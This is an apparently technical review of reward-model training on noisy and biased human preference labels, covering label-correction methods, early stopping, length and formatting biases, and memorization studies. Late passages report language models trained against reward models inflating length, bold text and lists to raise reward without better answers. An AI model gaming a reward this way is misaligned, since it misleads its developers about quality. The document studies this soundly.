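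Wang and colleagues at Fudan University improved their reward model by reversing HH-RLHF's lowest-margin labels. They also sorted the data by average margin, which they call preference strength, and trained a separate model on each tenth. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out labels, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

Label smoothing, a gentler correction, sets the recorded winner's target probability below 1, as Cohere's soft labels do. Both smoothing and reversing labels reduced the harm from the weakest pairs. Smoothing also helped with the strongest pairs, on which the training loss otherwise dropped quickly to zero as the model learned superficial patterns.

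The final comparison used three sets of validation labels: the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and the labels on which the two agreed. The corrected models were more stable across all three sets and did better overall. However, the uncorrected model scored higher on the original labels, where its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to noise.

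Random errors in the held-out labels can't explain that result, because they wouldn't put the less accurate model ahead. Either the raters' errors followed a pattern that the uncorrected model had learned, or the corrections removed judgements that the raters really held. GPT-4's labels support the first explanation, if GPT-4 was right about the disputed pairs.

### Discarding suspicious pairs

Small-loss selection needs a cutoff, and *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives one for training simulated robots. The reward model learns from comparisons between two short stretches of a robot's behaviour. If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.1, the model gives each true winner a probability of at least 90%, so a wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35.

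RIME recalculates this cutoff from the largest loss among the pairs it most recently accepted as correctly labelled. Because new kinds of behaviour can raise the loss on correct labels too, it adds a tolerance, which shrinks over time. It discards pairs whose loss is above the cutoff, unless the model gives the recorded winner a probability below one in a thousand, in which case it reverses the label and keeps the pair. The HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test, with its average margin of −5.86, would not quite qualify for reversal.

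A reward model with random initial weights is bad at selecting which labels to trust, and its mistakes build up. RIME therefore first trains the model to predict how unfamiliar each of the robot's states is. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME clearly outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks. The preferences came from a script that chose the stretch of behavior with the higher true reward, with some choices flipped at random, so the data contained no differences in taste.

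Language data are harder to filter because many preferences are close. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for DPO, but the argument also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose 60% of people would choose the better answer and 30% of the labels are flipped. A perfectly trained model then gives the better answer a probability of 54%. The loss is 0.62 for a correct label and 0.78 for a flipped one. A model halfway through training can easily be off by four percentage points, which is enough to erase that difference.

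ROPO reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. When its parameter α is 10, a label's weight in the gradient is 0.99 if the model scores both answers equally, but only 0.33 if the model assigns the label almost no probability of being correct. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the weight instead rises from 0.5 to 1. ROPO also alternates between training and discarding a fixed share of pairs with the highest loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate of the resulting language models fell by at most 4%.

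### SelectiveRM and its competitors

SelectiveRM, the 2026 method from Pan and colleagues, also considers what the model predicts for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items, here labels and predictions, with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is the distance between their two answers in a language model's representation, plus the loss between the label and the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the labels and trains on those, so it drops labels that conflict with the model's scores for similar answers.

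In the main experiment, each answer had its own label of good or bad, and the team flipped 20% of the labels. They compared SelectiveRM with fifteen other noise-handling methods, but not with ELR. The table gives the mean squared error on unflipped test labels for some of these methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
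| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Label Wave | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| ILDE (2025) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but Label Wave, which only chooses when to stop training, achieved about 70 to 77% of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training. This is some of the best evidence that early stopping works on preference labels. However, the setup differed a lot from normal reward-model training because only a small network was trained, for up to 600 epochs, on fixed representations from another reward model. Those representations may already have contained much of the information the labels were supposed to provide.

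The advantage didn't depend entirely on that choice. With representations from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, SelectiveRM reduced the error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 24%, compared with 36% in the main experiment. Language models trained with the reward models also scored higher on three safety tests, usually by only a few percent.

### Averaging several reward models

Weight averaging can reduce memorized errors without identifying suspicious pairs. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. Each run may store a wrong label in different weights, while features that help on many pairs should be similar across runs. Averaging would weaken the memorized labels more than the shared preferences.

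To test this, they swapped a quarter of the training labels. The averaged model fitted fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' scores, and it was more accurate on pairs unlike the training data. An error shared by many pairs would probably remain, because every run would learn it in a similar way.

The methods differ in what they assume about errors and in what a developer must supply:

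| Method | Errors it is suited to | Noise rate | Held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELR | Errors the model doesn't learn early | Not needed | For tuning; noisy ones suffice if errors are random |
| IDS | Chance results on rarely compared answers | Not needed | For choosing checkpoints; noisy ones suffice if errors are random |
| Reversing or smoothing by strength | Labels that conflict with most of the data | A share of pairs to correct | GPT-4's labels served to judge the result |
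| RIME | Random mistakes | Not needed | Not needed for filtering |
| ROPO | Random flips | A share of pairs to discard | Not needed for filtering |
| SelectiveRM | Labels that conflict with scores for similar answers | Estimated with Cleanlab | Noisy ones |
| WARM | Errors that each run memorizes differently | Not needed | Not needed for averaging |

### What happens to rare but correct labels?

A label may surprise the model because it is correct and the model hasn't learned the reason yet. Imagine 1,000 preference pairs. In 950 of them the longer answer is better because it covers more. In the other 50 the longer answer gives a wrong drug dose, so the shorter one is better. An early model has learned only that longer answers tend to win. Now flip 20% of the labels at random and let the model clean the data:

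| | Ordinary pairs | Drug-dose pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 760 correct, 190 wrong | 40 correct, 10 wrong |
| After discarding labels the model rejects | 760 correct, 0 wrong | 0 correct, 10 wrong |
| After reversing labels the model rejects | 950 correct, 0 wrong | 0 correct, 50 wrong |

Discarding reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1.3%, and reversing reduces it to 5%. But either method leaves only wrong labels on the drug-dose pairs, whereas 80% of the labels on those pairs were correct before. Average accuracy on new pairs could still rise, so a developer who checked only the average could miss the problem with drug doses.

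*Just Train Twice* (2021) takes the opposite approach, training a classifier briefly and then training a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method is meant for cases such as waterbirds photographed on land, which a model misclassifies if it relies on the background.

Giving the rejected labels five times the weight would fix the drug-dose pairs, where the correct labels would then outweigh the wrong ones by 200 to 10. But on the ordinary pairs, the wrong labels would outweigh the correct ones by 950 to 760, and the second model could learn to prefer incomplete answers. Whether to discard rejected labels or give them more weight depends on how many of them are wrong, which can't be determined from the early model's predictions. *Just Train Twice* tuned its settings on a small validation set with known groups.

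Correcting labels can also erase minority preferences. If 30% of raters prefer a short explanation of why the sky is blue, ordinary training reflects their disagreement in a smaller reward margin of 0.85. Discarding or reversing their labels makes the raters look unanimous, so the model still ranks the majority's choice first, but its margin no longer reflects the disagreement.

One reply is that most surprising labels really are wrong. In one noisy dataset, HH-RLHF, this is supported by GPT-4's disagreement with most of the lowest-margin labels. Models trained on such pairs also do worse than guessing, but this is weaker support, because a model trained only on the drug-dose pairs might learn to prefer shorter answers and then also fail on ordinary pairs. Reversing the labels with the highest losses didn't help on the small, high-quality dataset that Gao and colleagues used.

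SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers, not with those answers' labels. If the model misjudges every answer in a rare group, such as the drug-dose pairs, its predictions will support the mistake even when the group's labels are similar. The method also assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, but two answers that differ only in the dose may deserve very different ones. In Pan and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from discarding labels, and taking similarity into account reduced the error on HelpSteer only from 0.065 to 0.063.

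ROPO tries to make up for the data it discards by having the language model write new answers to the discarded prompts. This keeps the topic in the training data, but not the rater's judgement that a particular dose was wrong.

A more capable model might avoid the problem, because if it could already identify the correct dose, its predictions wouldn't conflict with the label. That could work for facts, though none of these experiments tested it. It would help less with minority tastes, where more knowledge doesn't settle which answer is better.

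A safer use of early predictions is to choose which pairs people check again. In the example, the model's predictions contradict 230 of the 1,000 labels. Careful raters could correct the 190 wrong ones among them and keep the 40 correct labels on drug doses, for less than a quarter of the cost of relabelling everything. They would still miss the ten wrong drug-dose labels, because the early model's predictions match those labels.

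## Does the order still help when the errors follow a pattern?

The learning order helps against systematic errors only when the network learns the true preference more easily than the error. A systematic error recurs across many pairs, so the network can learn it as early as the true preference, or sometimes earlier. In experiments on classifiers, the order has helped in some cases and not in others.

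### An illustration with quality and length

In an example far simpler than any real dataset, the answers in each preference pair can differ only in quality and length. One answer is always better. In a share q of the pairs, one answer is also longer, and the longer answer is equally likely to be better or worse. Raters always choose the longer answer when the lengths differ. When the lengths are equal, they choose the better answer 90% of the time.

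A linear reward model learns one weight for quality, w, and one for length, v. If the better answer is also longer, its margin is w + v. If it is shorter, its margin is w − v, so the model ranks it first only while w is larger than v.

Both weights start at zero. As with random flips, the first training step moves each weight in proportion to how often its feature agrees with the labels, minus how often it disagrees. For quality, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the equal-length pairs and zero on the others, where raters ignore quality. For length, it is 1 on the share q. The weights therefore move in the ratio

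quality : length = 0.8(1 − q) : q

With q = 0.3, the ratio is 0.56 to 0.30. At this point the model ranks the better answer first in every pair, including those where the better answer is shorter and raters always chose the longer one.

Further training reverses this. The table shows the weights with a learning rate of 0.01, when each step uses the average over all possible pairs:

| Training steps | Quality weight | Length weight | Margin of a better but shorter answer |
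|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | +0.10 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 1.13 | −0.01 |
| 2,000 | 1.39 | 1.88 | −0.49 |

The quality weight cannot exceed 2.20, because 10% of the labels on equal-length pairs favor the worse answer. No label favors the shorter answer, so the length weight grows as long as training continues. Even at its best, the model gives a better but shorter answer only about a 55% chance of winning.

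When the length weight overtakes the quality weight, the model's true accuracy drops from 100% to 85%. Its agreement with the raters rises from 78% to 93%, so the worse model would again score higher on held-out rater labels.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, so these errors don't come from memorization and would occur even if the model never saw a pair twice. Training for a single epoch therefore doesn't prevent them by itself, and neither does collecting more pairs from the same raters.

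With q = 0.5, the ratio is 0.40 to 0.50, and the model prefers longer answers from the first step. Early stopping can't help, because the model was never right at any earlier point. This happens whenever q is above 0.44, where the two sides of the ratio are equal.

The crossover also depends on how large each feature is in the model's internal representation. If the length feature is twice as large, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight moves the margin twice as far. Length then has four times the effect, and the crossover falls to q = 0.17. Length is probably easier for a language model to represent than whether an argument is sound, so assuming equal sizes may be optimistic.

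### What would ELR protect?

ELR strengthens whatever preference the model already has. In the illustration with q = 0.3, this works as intended if λ is 3 and the running average keeps up with the model's predictions. The penalty increases the quality weight on every pair, but increases the length weight only on pairs that differ in length. The quality weight therefore grows faster, the length weight doesn't overtake it, and the model keeps ranking the better answer first.

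Once the model has learned the error, the penalty counteracts correct labels. If the model gives the longer, worse answer of a pair an 80% chance of winning and a careful rater labels the pair correctly, the penalty slightly outweighs that label, just as it outweighed a wrong one in the earlier example.

A developer could run into this problem by starting from a reward model that already favours long answers and adding a few expert corrections. ELR would then treat the corrections as noise.

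### Do networks learn misleading cues first?

Research on misleading cues gives direct evidence that networks can learn the wrong pattern first. A misleading cue is a feature that accompanies the correct label in most training examples but isn't what the label means. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits, with each digit shown in its own colour in 99% of the images. They then tested the networks on images in which colour and digit were unrelated.

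| What the network had to recognize | Accuracy after training with the misleading cue | Accuracy after training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, with colour as the cue | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour, with digit as the cue | 99.97% | 100% |

The correlation was the same in both rows, but it did harm only when the cue was easier to learn than the target. With colour as the cue, the loss on images that followed the usual pairing quickly fell to near zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only after the network had fitted the other images.

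Nam and colleagues then made a network rely on the cue even more by training it with a loss function that other researchers had designed to resist label noise. This loss gives an example less influence when the network assigns its label a low probability. The exceptions had correct labels, but the network assigned those labels low probabilities, so the loss treated them like noise. This network did little better than guessing on the exceptions, while an ordinary one got about half of them right.

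Training a second network alongside this biased one, with more weight on the examples that the biased one got wrong, raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When an ordinary network replaced the biased one, accuracy was 49.9%. A method for resisting noise thus helped isolate the misleading cue, because it amplified what the network learned early.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition much like the crossover in the illustration. In their simplified model of training, the cue wins at first if

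cue strength × (2α − 1) > strength of the true feature

where α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If the cue agrees in 95% of examples, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the true feature. If it agrees in 60%, it has to be five times as strong.

Early in training, the examples that contradict the cue have an expected loss above log 2 (0.693) and all the others have an expected loss below it, even though every label is correct. Small-loss selection would keep the examples that support the cue and drop those that could correct the model's reliance on it.

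The same can happen without repeated data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small network that receives a fresh batch of examples at every step. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples.

They prove that the network learns the shortcut first. With enough inputs, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even after enough training to have learned the true rule if there had been no shortcut. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to be extremely rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, although it doesn't forget the shortcut.

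In that case, stopping early would leave the model with the shortcut but not the true rule. In the illustration with q = 0.3, the model instead learns the true preference first and the error later. The two cases differ in how easy each pattern is to learn and whether the exceptions to the shortcut are labeled correctly. In the experiments on cues, they are, so longer training can correct the mistake. Raters who always prefer the longer answer mislabel the exceptions, so their labels can't correct it.

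### Does early stopping work on naturally occurring errors?

Errors that follow simple rules can make early stopping almost useless. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to sort news texts by topic. They replaced labels at random in the English news, while the labels for headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages, came from keyword rules. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. Training and deciding when to stop both relied on noisy labels, but the test labels were clean.

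| Data | Wrong labels | Accuracy with clean training labels | With early stopping | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70%, random | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Yorùbá | 33%, from rules | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa | 50%, from rules | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Early stopping gained almost 42 points on the English data and nothing on the Hausa data. Using clean validation labels to choose the stopping point changed the Hausa accuracy by only about one point, so training apparently never produced a good checkpoint to select.

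Selecting low-loss examples made the results worse. Co-teaching reached only 31.7% on Hausa, even though Zhu and colleagues gave it the true error rate. With random errors, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one more than 90% of the time. Loss separated wrong and correct labels much less well when the labels came from rules, so BERT seems to have fitted both at similar speeds.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern in the errors, though. The Hausa training set had 2,045 headlines, while the English one had 108,000 texts. Wrong Hausa labels also heavily outnumbered correct ones for the "Nigeria" topic, and random noise could make early learning fail too if the most common label for a topic were wrong.

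*NoiseBench* (2024) allows a closer comparison because it has real and simulated errors for the same task, finding and classifying names in text. With simulated errors, the models followed the usual order: for the first few epochs, their predictions matched the clean labels better than the noisy ones. With real errors from experts, crowdworkers or automatic labeling, the models began to fit the errors immediately.

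The paper calls this "immediate memorization", but it also suggests that real errors contain patterns models can learn. If so, the models were partly learning errors early in training that would carry over to new text, which is hard to distinguish from memorization using training curves. Baygorrea and Gomes likewise caution that when errors depend on the input, their estimate of memorization in digit classifiers may include learnable patterns in the noise.

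### Why do some image experiments look better?

Web images gave a less clear result. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced between 0 and 80% of the images in two datasets with wrongly labeled ones from Google image search. Three to five people checked each web image, so the team knew which labels were wrong. For comparison, they gave random wrong labels to the same share of the original images. These are the results at 40% noise for networks that had already learned from another image dataset:

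| Dataset | Wrong labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Random | 81.6% | 61.0% | 20.6 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | From the web | 80.7% | 74.0% | 6.7 points |
| Stanford Cars | Random | 69.3% | 56.8% | 12.5 points |
| Stanford Cars | From the web | 82.2% | 81.4% | 0.8 points |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that when errors come from the web, networks may not learn the correct patterns first and early stopping may be less effective. The conclusion about early stopping follows from the small drops, but the one about learning order doesn't, because the drops could also be small if the errors did little harm.

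Some of the web errors seem quite likely to be harmless. Some wrong images for "ladybug" showed flies, and Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so a network that called every fly a ladybug would lose no accuracy on the test. Random relabeling is more damaging because it puts real ladybugs under other classes that are in the test. On Stanford Cars, even the best accuracy was 13 points higher with web errors than with random ones, which also suggests that the web errors did less harm.

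A small drop from best to final accuracy isn't good evidence that a network learned errors early, because the drop can be small even when errors are random. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) found almost no drop in larger, deeper image networks, even though they eventually fitted every random label.

Human errors on CIFAR-10 allow a better test because the true labels are known. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three online workers label each of the 50,000 training images. They built several sets of labels from the answers, with error rates from 9% to 40%. They also made an artificial copy of each set, with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes but with the mistakes placed on random images within each class.

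With ordinary training, accuracy was 4.4 to 9.0 points lower on the human labels than on the artificial copies. Networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily. The error rates were the same, so the difference must come from which images were mislabeled. Workers tended to mislabel ambiguous images, and images with similar features often had similar mistakes.

ELR is the exception in this experiment. On CIFAR-10, it did 0.5 to 1.6 points better with the human labels than with the artificial ones, though on CIFAR-100 it did about one point worse. Still, the CIFAR-10 result shows that early learning can work even when errors depend on the input.

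A likely reason is that wrong labels were still a minority in most groups of similar images. Wei and colleagues report that workers confused trucks and automobiles about 25 to 30% of the time, much more often than they confused other classes. Most trucks probably still had the label "truck", so the network could learn the right class from them. In the quality-and-length illustration, by contrast, every pair with a better but shorter answer has the wrong label.

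Small groups of images can be an exception even in CIFAR-10. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared how often networks predicted an image's label when they had trained on that image and when they hadn't. It found a tight cluster of deer images that people had often labeled "horse". Networks predicted "horse" for such an image even when they hadn't trained on it, so they had learned the mistake from similar images. Neither early stopping nor a check by a network that hasn't seen the image would be likely to catch the mistake.

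The paper predicted that this sort of learning would be more common with human errors than with artificial ones, but more of the artificial wrong labels had low memorization scores. That doesn't necessarily mean networks learned more of the artificial errors as patterns, because a label can also get a low score if the network rarely predicts it, whether or not it trained on the image.

### When can early learning remove a systematic error?

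Early learning can remove a systematic error only if the error is rare, hard to represent or opposed by a stronger shared pattern. The illustration shows roughly how much each condition matters.

If lengths differ in only 5% of pairs instead of 30%, the quality weight stays larger than the length weight for about 11,000 steps instead of just under 1,000. That gives a developer much more time to stop training, but the length weight still eventually becomes larger.

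If the length feature is half as large as the quality feature, the crossover rises from q = 0.44 to 0.76. The model would then start out preferring the better answers even if raters chose by length in three quarters of all pairs. Pretraining affects this condition most directly, because it determines which features are easy to use before the reward model sees any labels.

The rest of the data can permanently keep an error out of the model's rankings. Suppose that lengths differ in 10% of pairs and that raters choose the longer answer in 70% of those, whatever its quality. The weights then settle at about 1.90 for quality and 1.61 for length. The model keeps ranking the better answer first when it is shorter, although 70% of the labels on those pairs are wrong.

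This protection comes partly from the model's simplicity, since it applies a single quality weight to all pairs. A larger model could learn that quality counts for less when lengths differ, and would then copy the raters' choices on those pairs too. More capacity helps a network fit random errors without disturbing the shared pattern, but here it would help the network learn the raters' systematic error.

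The same calculation applies to the earlier example of dead links, where raters get 80% of labels wrong on a tenth of the pairs and 5% wrong on the rest. If the dead link is always in the worse answer, the first step moves the quality and link weights in the ratio 0.75 to 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.01, the model would prefer the answers without dead links for roughly 5,000 steps, even though most labels on those pairs favor the answer with the dead link.

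But if the link feature were more than about 3.5 times as large as the quality feature, the model would score the dead links higher from the start. This is plausible because a web address is easy to detect in a text, but a reward model with only the text as input can't detect whether the link works.

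## Which rater errors do reward models learn as if they were preferences?

Reward models readily learn to prefer answers that are long, formatted or compliant, and they apply these preferences to new answers. When raters err in the same direction, the model learns their errors too. But some of these preferences are reasonable, and others are stronger in the models than in the raters whose choices trained them.

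### Telling a habit from a memorized label

A model that agrees with a rater's label may have learned a general habit or memorized that one pair. Training again without the pair separates the two cases. If the model still predicts the rater's choice, it must have learned it from other pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova use this test in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. For each pair they calculate

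counterfactual memorization = P(chosen wins, pair in training) − P(chosen wins, pair held out)

where each probability is an average over several trained models. If the chosen answer gets a probability of 0.9 when the pair is in training and 0.3 when it isn't, the score is 0.6, and the label needed a lot of memorizing. With 0.9 and 0.85 the score is only 0.05.

The researchers used two datasets in which people judged answers to their own questions. PRISM has 57,900 pairs of answers from about 1,400 users, with answers written by 21 language models. The English part of the Community dataset has 137,000 pairs, all written by one language model. For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, each on a different subset of the pairs. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was held out of the other five. All of a user's pairs were included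 or held out together, so the models couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices.

Training lasted three epochs because the study was about memorization. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after the first epoch, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community, and had dropped to 63% and 69% by the end.

To find out which pairs the reward models had to memorize, the team described each answer by 84 features, such as length, emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They then used a small network to predict how well the reward models did on each pair, based on the differences between the two answers and information about the users and the language models.

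### Which labels did the models have to memorize?

In PRISM, the preference for long answers carried over to unseen pairs. The reward models tended to predict the rater's choice without training on the pair when the rater had chosen the longer answer, but they usually had to train on it to get it right when the rater had chosen a much shorter one. Among the pairs that the models predicted correctly only after training on them, the chosen answers were typically brief, sometimes a single word.

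Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia and prefers "Canberra" to two paragraphs about the city's history. A reward model that scores longer answers higher can fit this preference label only by memorizing it.

Similarly, the models easily predicted that an answer would win if it did what the user asked, but they had to memorize cases in which the user preferred a refusal or an answer with a disclaimer.

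The evidence from Community is weaker. Different measures of length gave conflicting results, and refusals were very rare. One language model wrote all the answers, so the two in each pair probably differed less.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe the length result as overgeneralization, but it shows only that the models rely on length, not that they rely on it too much. Any useful but imperfect rule would produce the same pattern. For example, if longer answers really are better 60% of the time and a model has learned exactly that, it will still mispredict the exceptions when they are held out, and after three epochs it will have fitted many of the exceptions it trained on.

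The reward models memorized clear-cut pairs the most. PRISM's users scored each answer from 1 to 100, and the further apart the two scores were, the better the models did on pairs they had trained on. The score gap had only about a third as much effect on held-out pairs. The paper calls this a misallocation because an ideal model would predict the obvious cases from general rules and memorize the difficult ones.

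In PRISM, the training loss may have caused part of this effect, because it included a term for the difference between the users' scores. The paper quotes the Llama 2 developers' finding that such a term helped on clearly separated pairs and hurt on similar ones. But the effect also appeared in Community, which has no such scores. There the team estimated how clear-cut a pair was from prompts that several users had answered.

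The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier calculation, in which pairs with negative margins have the most influence on training. A rater can strongly prefer the response that the model scores lower, as a user who much prefers "Canberra" would.

The reward models also learned patterns that came from how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the best predictor of their performance was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the users did, presumably by recognizing their styles. Judging answers by which model wrote them usually works, but it fails whenever a usually weaker model writes the better answer.

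In Community, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. The paper finds no difference in their English or topics and concludes that the models memorized this user trait.

The study can't rule out the simpler explanation that these users chose more randomly, which would make their labels harder to predict and require more memorizing. Unusual but consistent tastes could produce the same result. In either case, a developer who cleaned the data by removing surprising labels would remove a disproportionate share of these users' labels.

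### What would early stopping keep?

The following invented numbers show how a model with a strong preference for length might treat four kinds of label:

| The rater chose | Probability when held out | Probability when in training | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer, better answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A longer, worse answer | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A shorter, better answer | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
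| A shorter, worse answer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The second row is a rater error that the model treats almost exactly like a true preference, and the third is a correct label that looks like a slip. If the model learns habits early in training and exceptions late, stopping early would keep the first two kinds of label and lose the other two. It would remove rater errors that go against the habit but leave those that agree with it.

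Verhoeven and colleagues measured models at the end of training, so their results don't show what the models learned first. Neither dataset records which labels are wrong. Each pair was held out only five times, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. The links between features and memorization are correlations. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but most reward models in use are larger.

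Early stopping may also do less harm than the table suggests. These models trained well past their best stopping point and still mispredicted held-out pairs in which the shorter answer won. Memorizing the "Canberra" label evidently hadn't taught them when a short answer is better, so stopping before they memorized it would have made little difference on new questions. Discarding or reversing such labels, as with the rare drug-dose pairs, does more lasting damage because a better model could have learned from them.

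### How early, and from how little data?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets and tracked individual pairs of answers through training. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains better and worse answers that a language model was instructed to write.

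They measured each training pair's margin after each of epochs two to five and averaged the results. Most averages were close to zero. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive average. In pairs with a large negative average, the model had scored the rejected answer higher, and that answer was nearly always the longer one.

If an exception's average stays strongly negative until the fifth epoch, the model can't have memorized it for most of that time. This fits the idea that models learn length first and exceptions later. But Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch to reduce noise, and that is when a model would learn either length or quality first.

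Their results do suggest why length has so much influence:

| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models weren't very accurate, and always picking the longer answer achieves nearly half of their improvement over guessing. On WebGPT, for example, picking the longer answer is 55.7% accurate, compared with 61.5% for the reward model. Even a slight preference for length in the labels can dominate a model's scores when the model has learned little else that predicts them.

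A reward model can also learn a bias from very few pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all samples containing bold text or lists from preference data, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. After one epoch, they tested the reward models on 200 pairs of answers that were identical apart from the formatting. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

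| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, a batch of 128 pairs contains about one biased pair. The models saw each pair only once and still learned the habit, as in the quality-and-length example.

The test is a much better measure of whether a reward model favors bold text than of how strongly it does. When two answers differ only in their bold text, even a tiny positive weight on bold is enough to make the model prefer the bold version. A model that prefers the bold version in 88% of these pairs might still rank a good plain answer above a poor bold one.

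A reward model's small preferences can matter more once a language model trains against it, because adding bold text is easier than improving an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that this training increased the use of bold and lists with every reward model they tried, including the one trained without formatted samples. Length had an even larger effect in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. On WebGPT, the language model's reward rose considerably during training, but only 2% of the gain remained when they compared answers of similar length.

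They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. The language model trained with this formula beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the one trained with the real reward model. However, the judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers.

### Is the habit in the labels, or does the model add it?

Some of these habits clearly come from the labels. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons instead of helpfulness data, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length. They point out that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless. Whether a language model trained this way favours long answers therefore depends at least partly on what the labels reward.

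Raters' habits also differ. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers that were longer or contained more bold text and lists. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links. The human users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, did not favour emojis or links, but Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with links, even dead ones.

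*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models go beyond the labels. The team had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each habit, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The team then compared these votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same data.

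A reward model can prefer structured answers more often than raters did without exaggerating the raters' preference. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. In the test, the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. If structure raises an answer's chance of winning to 65.5% and the two answers differ in nothing else, a well-calibrated model scores the structured one higher by log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64, so it ranks that answer first every time. The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the test pairs, so the majority must usually have preferred the structured version too.

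With jargon, by contrast, answers that used it won 54.4% of the time against answers that didn't in the training sample, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the test pairs. They did equally badly on vagueness. Across all five habits, as the feature got stronger, human preference tended to fall slightly (a correlation of −0.12) and model preference tended to rise clearly (+0.36). Calibration can't explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

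The raters who labeled the training data may not have made a mistake here. Technical terms often appear in answers by people who know the subject, so choosing those answers can be sensible. The test added technical terms without adding any expertise, for instance by turning a plain remark about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The models seem to have learned a reasonable association and applied it where it doesn't hold.

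If a reward model's bias came only from the labels, removing the pairs that teach it should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues tested this for length by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so something else that predicts the labels must correlate with length.

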